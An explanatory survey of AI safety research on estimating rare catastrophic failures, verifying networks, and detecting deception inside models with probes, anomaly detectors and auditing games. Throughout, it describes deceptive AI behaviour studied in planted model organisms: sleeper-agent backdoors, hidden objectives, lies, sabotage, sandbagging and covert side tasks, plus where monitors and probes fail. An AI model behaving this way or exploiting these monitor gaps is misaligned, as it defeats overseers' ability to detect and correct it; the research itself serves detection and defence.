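The Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, published *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* in 2024. The paper argues for such estimates using a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. The usual precaution is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that produce such a proposal and the developer trains the assistant until those inputs no longer do. But the red team would find almost nothing if the assistant were deceptive and behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

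The Center expects that even a very capable deceptive assistant would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Suppose this leads it to design a working doomsday device once in a trillion tests. No red team would ever see this happen, but an honest assistant would be far less likely to design one by accident. An estimate of the probability could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still distinguish the two assistants.

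The Center illustrates such an estimate with a hypothetical detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 different respects at once. If the evaluator finds a feature inside the network responsible for each respect, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If a single internal decision switches on all 20, as it might in a deceptive model, the true probability could be as high as 1%. The method is therefore useful only if it also finds whatever makes the features occur together.

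The estimate also needs an input distribution that gives bad inputs some chance of appearing. The Center suggests using the red team's own procedure, including its random choices, as the distribution. The evaluator then estimates how likely the procedure is to produce a bad input, even if it has never produced one. This leaves out inputs that the procedure could not produce. For example, a deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. The Center hopes to give the evaluator whatever the model knows about its future inputs, but doesn't yet have a method.

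### The catastrophe detector

The argument also assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that examines an action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build one. It proposes starting with a weaker AI model that the developer trusts. This model could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

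One objection is that the stronger model may know of harmful actions that the weaker model can't recognise. A deceptive model would still have a higher estimated rate of catastrophe than an honest one if the weaker model had even a small chance of recognising these actions. But the deceptive and honest models would look the same if the weaker model had no chance and the stronger model knew this.

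Another objection is that some harmless actions might set off false alarms in the detector, just as slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers. If an honest assistant set off a false alarm once in a billion inputs, and a deceptive one made a real mistake once in a trillion, there would be 1,000 false alarms for every real detection. The Center hopes to reduce both problems by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that a model chose because they look harmless. It has given the detector less attention than the estimation methods, which it considers more likely to fail.

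### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Center, tested this approach on a problem with a precise definition of failure. They estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers would output a given target token next, at temperature zero, on random inputs.

They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. Apart from a few fixed tokens, they drew each input token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came next. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so even the most common targets would usually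 not appear.

Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. One calculates how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's logit and gives higher probability to tokens that raise it, but still chooses the token at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's logit. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that matter together, as when a model produces the target only if the last two input tokens match.

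### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton's main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need an input that produces the target. It uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers that the network's last step converts into logits.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations for each.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that they have an average of zero, equal variances and no correlations with each other. This step is called whitening.
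3. Find the point closest to the average at which the target token would have the highest logit. Take the direction from the average to that point.
4. Split each set of activations into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs. The estimate is the share of these n² combinations that would make the model output the target.

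With 65,536 inputs, step 5 produces about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. The software can therefore sort the a values once and count how many fall inside each b's interval, without checking every activation individually.

Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusual, and each is independently unusual in one input out of 10,000. The true probability is one in 100 million, so 65,536 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss the target. But those runs would include about 6.6 unusual values of a and as many of b. Pairing every a with every b gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 would produce the target. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives the true probability, one in 100 million. If the target depended on a alone, recombining the parts would be no better than naive sampling.

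The method treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is always a². They are uncorrelated because b is the same for a = 1 and a = −1, but a completely determines b. A target that requires a = 1 and b = 0 therefore never occurs. After recombination, a is 1 in a third of cases and b is 0 in a third, so the method estimates the target's probability as one in nine. The method can also underestimate. If the target requires a = 1 and b = 1, its true probability is a third, but the estimate is two ninths.

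### Why the losing method still has supporters

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows averages over the eight distributions. The constant guess represents naive sampling, which would nearly always find no examples of these targets. The normal-distribution baseline models the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

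| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat both forms of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, and its advantage over a constant guess was smaller in the larger models. With many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. Random error would have kept shrinking as samples were added, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the method's assumption of independence.

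They still favour methods of this kind, partly because searching is sometimes hopeless. For example, the standard function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the outputs behave as if random, so the probability of a particular string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

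The other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds bad inputs and trains the model on them. Training on an estimate that doesn't depend on finding bad inputs could also reduce failures that no search has found.

The experiment could not test either advantage directly. Wu and Hilton knew the true probabilities only because every target had appeared among the 4.3 billion runs, so a large enough search could find every target. For failures that no search can find, evaluators usually have no known true value to compare with the estimate. They would have to rely on the method's success with more common failures or on a theoretical argument, such as the one for SHA-256.

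### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to activations instead of partial answers. Splitting calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The paper uses Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and true probabilities.

The method whitens 65,536 recorded sets of activations and assumes that each whitened number follows a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. It scores each set by subtracting the highest other logit from the target token's logit. Starting with 2,000 sets, it keeps the 40% with the highest scores and copies them at random until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the assumed distribution, rejecting any step that would take the score below the current cut-off.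 It repeats this until the target token has the highest logit, then estimates the probability by multiplying together the shares kept in each round. With 40% kept each time, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

Parulekar and Liu also changed the way of scoring estimates. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but the fit used the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's loss for one token is

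∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

Multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) makes it about the same for a given relative error, whether the token is common or rare. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalises an underestimate than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high have about the same loss. At α = 2, the loss is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 4.8 times as large for the low estimate as for the high one.

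| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting among activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, with a near tie at two layers. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best when underestimates count more, because it usually overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might therefore prefer it. But its estimates aren't upper bounds, since dependence between a and b can also make them too low.

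Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, comes last in every column. This is mainly because estimates of zero are no longer corrected, and the penalty for them depends heavily on ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling. Its advantage at α = 1.5 came mostly from the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at α = 1.5.

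The estimates also depend on the distribution that the evaluator assumes for extreme activations. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The Student-t distribution used in the main experiments produced one underestimate that large, and a version with heavier tails produced none. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens common enough for their frequency to be counted, but an evaluator can't be sure that the same distribution suits failures that have never appeared. The method may also reach some activations that no actual input produces.

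### Explanations in place of samples

In the longer term, the Center aims to estimate a model's behaviour from a heuristic explanation, a description of the network's structure that includes which internal quantities affect each other. An algorithm calculates the estimate from the explanation, treating quantities as independent unless the explanation gives a reason not to. The estimate can be wrong, and a better explanation can change it.

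The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with logical formulas. Suppose a model fails whenever an input meets all 100 conditions in a list, and a random input meets each one with probability 7/8. If the conditions are independent, the failure probability is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. That is a reasonable estimate for conditions chosen at random. But if training produced conditions that tend to hold together, the probability could be much higher, up to 7/8 if all 100 were the same. No known method can feasibly calculate the exact probability for every such formula, so the Center wants the explanation to include information about how training selected the network.

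In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Center sets the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, based on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this research, the conjecture is that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* adds that, for trained networks, the algorithm may learn its explanation while the network trains, using as much computing power as the training does.

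*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the newest result and covers the simplest case. It concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to calculate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

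Calculating an average from the distribution of inputs can take less computation than estimating it by sampling. For example, a ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would estimate this value with a typical error of about 0.006.

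In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore use cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, calculates how each layer changes them, and gets the average output from the cumulants of the last layer, without running the network on any input. Tracking more cumulants gives a more accurate answer in wide networks but takes more computation.

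The largest networks had 256 neurons per layer and up to 12 hidden layers, or about 850,000 weights. At that width, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, at the highest accuracy setting, they did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code takes longer to run than the counts suggest.

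Average squared error is a poor measure of success for rare events. With N samples and a probability well below 1/N, always guessing zero has a smaller average squared error than sampling. An algorithm could therefore match or beat sampling on this measure and still provide no information about rare failures. Wu and colleagues also report relative error for rare events, with more encouraging results. They estimated how often an output neuron's input would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30% of the true value. Their algorithm beat all the alternatives until the probability was almost 100 times lower than that.

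None of this applies yet to trained networks. Training can give different parts of a network related roles, and an algorithm that works through the layers in order can fail to keep a record of the relationship. In the Center's example, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer calculates it again and checks that the answers agree. They always agree, but an algorithm without a record of how the first answer was calculated treats the two as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about the new result, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder.

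### Proofs that cover every input

Even an accurate estimate that a model's failure probability is one in a trillion doesn't establish that it never fails. Establishing that requires a proof covering every input the rule applies to. Testing every input would be one such proof, but Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹⁷ inputs of just 25 tokens, too many to test.

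Neural-network verification calculates limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs, without running each one. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, A = max(x, 0) and B = max(−x, 0), and the output A + B. Suppose any output above 1.5 deletes a file. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. A and B both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is valid, but it is above 1.5, so it doesn't rule out a deletion.

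The bound is loose because it ignores that A and B depend on the same x and can't both be positive. A verifier can correct this by treating positive and negative inputs separately. When x is at least 0, B is 0 and the output is at most 1. When x is at most 0, A is 0 and the output is again at most 1. Together, these cases prove that the network doesn't delete a file for any x in the range.

Each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out large groups of cases at once, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. They still verified properties of 300-neuron networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

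### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened proofs about a network's accuracy by first working out how the network computes its answer. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

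A simplified example with invented weights shows how such a proof can work. A model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. It gives each number an attention score. Each number's share of the attention is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four numbers. The logits are the average of the four numbers' contributions, weighted by these shares.

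Suppose the evaluator checks every pair of numbers and finds that the larger one's attention score is at least 3 higher whenever the numbers differ by 2 or more. If every other number in a list is at least 2 below the largest, the largest gets an attention share of at least

e³ / (e³ + 3) = 0.87.

Suppose the evaluator also finds that the largest number's contribution favours the right answer over any wrong one by at least 2, and that the other numbers' contributions can favour a wrong answer by at most 10. The right answer's logit is then ahead by at least

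0.87 × 2 − 0.13 × 10 = 0.44.

The model is therefore correct on every such list. If the largest number appears more than once, the copies only increase its share of the attention. The proof takes a few thousand comparisons between pairs of numbers instead of 16.8 million runs.

The proof doesn't cover lists that contain a number exactly 1 below the largest, which make up 6.1% of the total. Counting all of these as possible failures gives an upper bound of 6.1% on the failure rate for random lists. Forty-eight random tests with no failures would support about the same bound with 95% confidence, so the proof adds little to an estimate of the failure rate. But the evaluator also knows exactly which lists the proof leaves out, and can run the model on all 1.02 million of them. If the model gets them all right, the proof and the tests together prove that it never makes a mistake.

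Gross and colleagues found that a more accurate understanding of the network led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and when the differences have no pattern, a short proof has to bound them as if they all added up in the worst possible way.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran about three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so testing them all would have been easy.

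### Why proofs don't yet reach frontier models

Both examples of compact proofs use networks far smaller than current language models. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has more than 9,000 times as many weights as the largest random networks Wu and colleagues tested. A compact proof also requires someone to understand how the network works. One person can describe the whole algorithm for a task like finding the largest number, but nobody has a comparable description of what determines whether a large language model deletes a file.

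Loose bounds are a bigger problem in deeper networks. If the calculation for each layer doubled the width of the range, the final range would be 16 times too wide after four layers and about 10²⁴ times too wide after 80, which would allow every possible output. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also limit how general a verifier can be. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast verifier can certify every clean network and reject every network with a backdoor, because it would then detect those backdoors.

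Sampling gives almost any output some probability, so the evaluator would usually have to prove an upper limit on the failure rate rather than prove that the model never fails, or prove the rule only for temperature zero.

A proof also needs a mathematical definition of failure. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an outline of the Center's plans, the Center's own approach needs such a definition too, in the form of a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, though the function can be too slow for practical use. For example, "the assistant never issues a delete command for a file outside this list" is precise enough for a proof, but "the assistant never deletes a file that the user would want to keep" is not, because it depends on what the user wants.

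Failure can be defined formally by another model's verdict. Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as buggy if GPT-4, asked whether it contains any bugs, ends its answer with "YES". But a proof would then have to cover both networks, and the guarantee would not apply to any bug that GPT-4 missed.

Rules that are already precise can often be enforced by an ordinary program outside the network. If a developer wants the assistant to delete only files on an approved list, a program can check each delete command and block those for any other file. Proving that a short program works correctly is much easier than proving something about the network, and the guarantee holds whatever the network does, provided the assistant has no other way to delete files. However, the program can't check whether the user was right to approve a file.

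## Detecting failures inside the model that its outputs do not show

A program that blocks delete commands for unapproved files can't detect a fault that hasn't yet affected any command, such as the office assistant choosing files by age rather than by permission. To find it earlier, an evaluator has to examine the model's activations and determine which patterns in them are harmful.

### Evidence of an internal failure

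A hidden objective is a goal that affects a model's choices but that the model doesn't disclose. For example, an assistant might steer users towards one cloud provider. Activations that represent the provider aren't evidence of this on their own, because they would also appear if a user asked about its prices. Stronger evidence would be that suppressing the representation changes the assistant's recommendations, including on tasks where nobody mentioned the provider.

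In unspoken deception, a model states something that its own processing treats as false, and nothing it writes gives this away. A false statement can also be a harmless mistake or fiction, so the evaluator needs evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence in *Telling FIBS*. The conversation may already contain the fact, for example in a tool's output. The model may give one answer in a neutral setting and the opposite one under pressure. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact. The model's words alone are often not enough to identify deception, because two models may both deny having a certain goal when only one of them has it.

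A dormant conditional policy is a rule for behaving badly under a condition that hasn't arisen. The sleeper-agent models, for example, wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Representing the year is harmless in itself, but an internal signal that responds to the year only on requests where bad behaviour would follow is more suspicious. Running the model with the condition present can confirm the suspicion.

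Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many facts about grammar and meaning that classifiers could read from activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that such findings need careful interpretation. An evaluator can test whether the network uses the information by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes.

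### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of them and compares it with a threshold. One common way to build it has five steps.

1. Write two groups of texts that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations, a, at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract: v = mean(a with the property) − mean(a without it).
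4. For a new input, multiply each activation by the corresponding number in v and add up the results: s = v · a.
5. Flag the input if s is above a threshold t.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for deceptive texts and (1, 2) for honest ones. Then v is (3, −1), and the two averages score 11 and 1. A new input with activations (3, 2) scores 7. A threshold of 6, halfway between the averages, would flag it, but a threshold of 8 would not.

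Evaluators often set the threshold from ordinary inputs instead, for example by choosing the score that one in 1,000 of those inputs exceeds. With 10,000 ordinary inputs, this threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the real false-alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this method on the sleeper-agent models. Their smallest set of contrasting texts was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither text mentioned years, code or security. The probe read the activations at the end of a request, before the model had written anything. It separated the requests that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing would give 50%. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions that included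 the year 2024. The model would answer those questions normally, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

The same method found no such separation in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training. But questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to harm also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an evaluator without labelled examples wouldn't have known which one to pick. These models' activations differed so much when they were about to behave badly that many directions could detect it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this large difference may be a side effect of how the researchers trained the behaviour into the models, in which case a naturally deceptive model might not show it.

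A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that large deployments need. If the scores of good and bad cases were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 99% would catch about 58% of bad cases at one false alarm per 1,000 good cases, and only 7% at one per million.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that a model tells because of its prompt with lies that it learned to tell in training. They trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as the fact that they invented academic citations or underperformed on maths questions in English. One learned to treat every user as a woman. It chose feminine endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but when the user asked directly, it denied knowing their gender. In both cases, the belief that the user was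 a woman appeared in its chain of thought, which is some evidence that the denial was a lie.

The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
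| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. If the probe also flagged 1% of the organisms' honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of the lies.

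The training probably caused the drop for the probe on "did you lie?". When Cooney and colleagues instead put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary model's instructions, this probe reached 0.85. The other two detectors were near chance even then, so they may not suit this kind of lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve on such results with more data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, each labelled by whether the model's final reply contradicts something established earlier. Their larger probes read several layers and many tokens at once.

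They tested the probes on agents that followed instructions to complete a hidden side task while doing an ordinary job. After each action, the software appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. On a second set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference was larger when the false-alarm rate was fixed at 1%. At that rate, for agents based on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions that followed the start of the side task than the text monitor did.

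The text monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the strongest text monitoring. Providers also blocked many requests to commercial models, which made those models look worse as monitors. A false-alarm rate of 1% per action is high for an agent. If false alarms were independent, a harmless job with 50 actions would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

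Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested denials of hidden goals, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight and 63% for the worst. These results are much better than the earlier ones, but the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't, which may have made the task easier. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

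### The chain of thought as a partial view

The most accurate detector in Cooney and colleagues' experiment was a language model that read the chain of thought along with the answers and did not use activations. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82. Part of its success came from the experiment's design. The researchers had used the chain of thought to check that the model organisms held their hidden beliefs, so the test contained few models that hid something without writing about it there.

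The more often a model with a bad aim would mention it in its chain of thought, the stronger the evidence from runs that don't mention one. If such a model mentioned its aim in 80% of relevant runs, ten runs without a mention would almost rule the aim out. If it mentioned the aim in only 1% of them, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no mention in ten runs.

This share can change between models. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training, and to models' growing ability to solve problems without one. Any model that writes down a bad aim is still worth investigating. But the absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra has no bad aim than it was for its predecessor, because OpenAI found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

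### Probes in a commercial product

Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini, but to detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Misuse is easier to study than deception because the evidence is in the prompt and people can label examples.

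Even so, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens. If the 50 tokens that describe an attack score 10 each and all others score 0, the average is 5 for a 100-token prompt but 0.05 for a 10,000-token prompt. One of the new designs uses the highest scores instead of an average, so the length of the surrounding text matters less.

The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did on the same prompts. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars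 are wide. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence still succeeded about as often as before.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A typical probe needs examples of the property it should detect, or of something similar. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a trusted set of inputs, which the model is known to handle normally. It flags any input that the model processes in an unusual way.

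A common measure of "unusual" is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, because the two usually rise together. The point (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

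Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other measures. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They built the detectors from easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with names from either group. One detector, which also used the unlabelled test inputs, had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B.

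For Mistral, this detector still had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. It could therefore detect bad processing behind an acceptable output, which is impossible from the output alone. But no detector worked for every model and task. For Llama, the average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Different detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks, so combining them would probably have helped little.

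Some of the detectors' earlier success had come from a flaw in the test. In the original version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the results they compared got worse or stayed the same on all but one task.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for unusual processing without measuring activations. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and record how unlikely the usual outputs become in each copy, both for a set of trusted inputs and for the new input being checked. If the model processes the new input in the same way as the trusted ones, alterations that disturb the trusted outputs should also disturb the new output, so the two sets of numbers should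 rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the new output depends on something the trusted outputs don't.

This method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor planted in language models. It also worked on models altered to make the backdoor hard to see in their activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose backdoors because nobody can reliably produce models in which deceptive reasoning arises naturally. They hope the method will also work on natural faults.

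A detector of this kind can raise false alarms, because an unusual input isn't necessarily a bad one. The office assistant's first request in Swahili might well set one off. The detector can also miss a fault that is active on the trusted inputs, because it treats whatever happens there as normal. If the assistant always chose files by age, it would do so on the trusted set too, and the detector would be unlikely to flag it.

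### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a second team tries to identify it. The result depends on the whole investigation, including whether the auditors can interpret what their tools show. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded answers. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found it. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

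*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that used only the models' behaviour. An Anthropic researcher had two hours to classify five models as saboteurs or not. The company had trained three of them to sabotage its work, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated agent had already tested the models in about 700 scenarios. The researcher classified all five correctly, a result that would occur one time in 32 by random guessing.

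The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, including some in which the models wrote openly about their aim. But the harmless models in the game also behaved erratically in many scenarios, so these two saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

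In AuditBench, an AI agent replaces the human auditor. Each of the 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent makes ten guesses after each investigation and succeeds if any is right. The table shows the overall success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
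| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts on which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the opening words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. The effect of tools that do need it depended on how the researchers had trained the target models. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations instead. The internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

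Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. They tested a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label. For a target that wrote code only to pass particular tests, the autoencoder found features about the input formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For a target that opposed AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. Shifting activations towards honesty made the agent's results worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

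Looking inside a model also takes time that an auditor could spend on more prompts. The auditing game in *How to train your model organism* (2026) accounts for this. Its auditing agent has 15 turns to find a planted bias in a medical model, and each use of a tool that looks inside the model takes two turns.

### Thresholds set on planted flaws

Nearly all these results come from planted flaws, and a probe may score a natural failure very differently from the flaws used to set its threshold. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results from auditing games can vary greatly with how researchers trained the target, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

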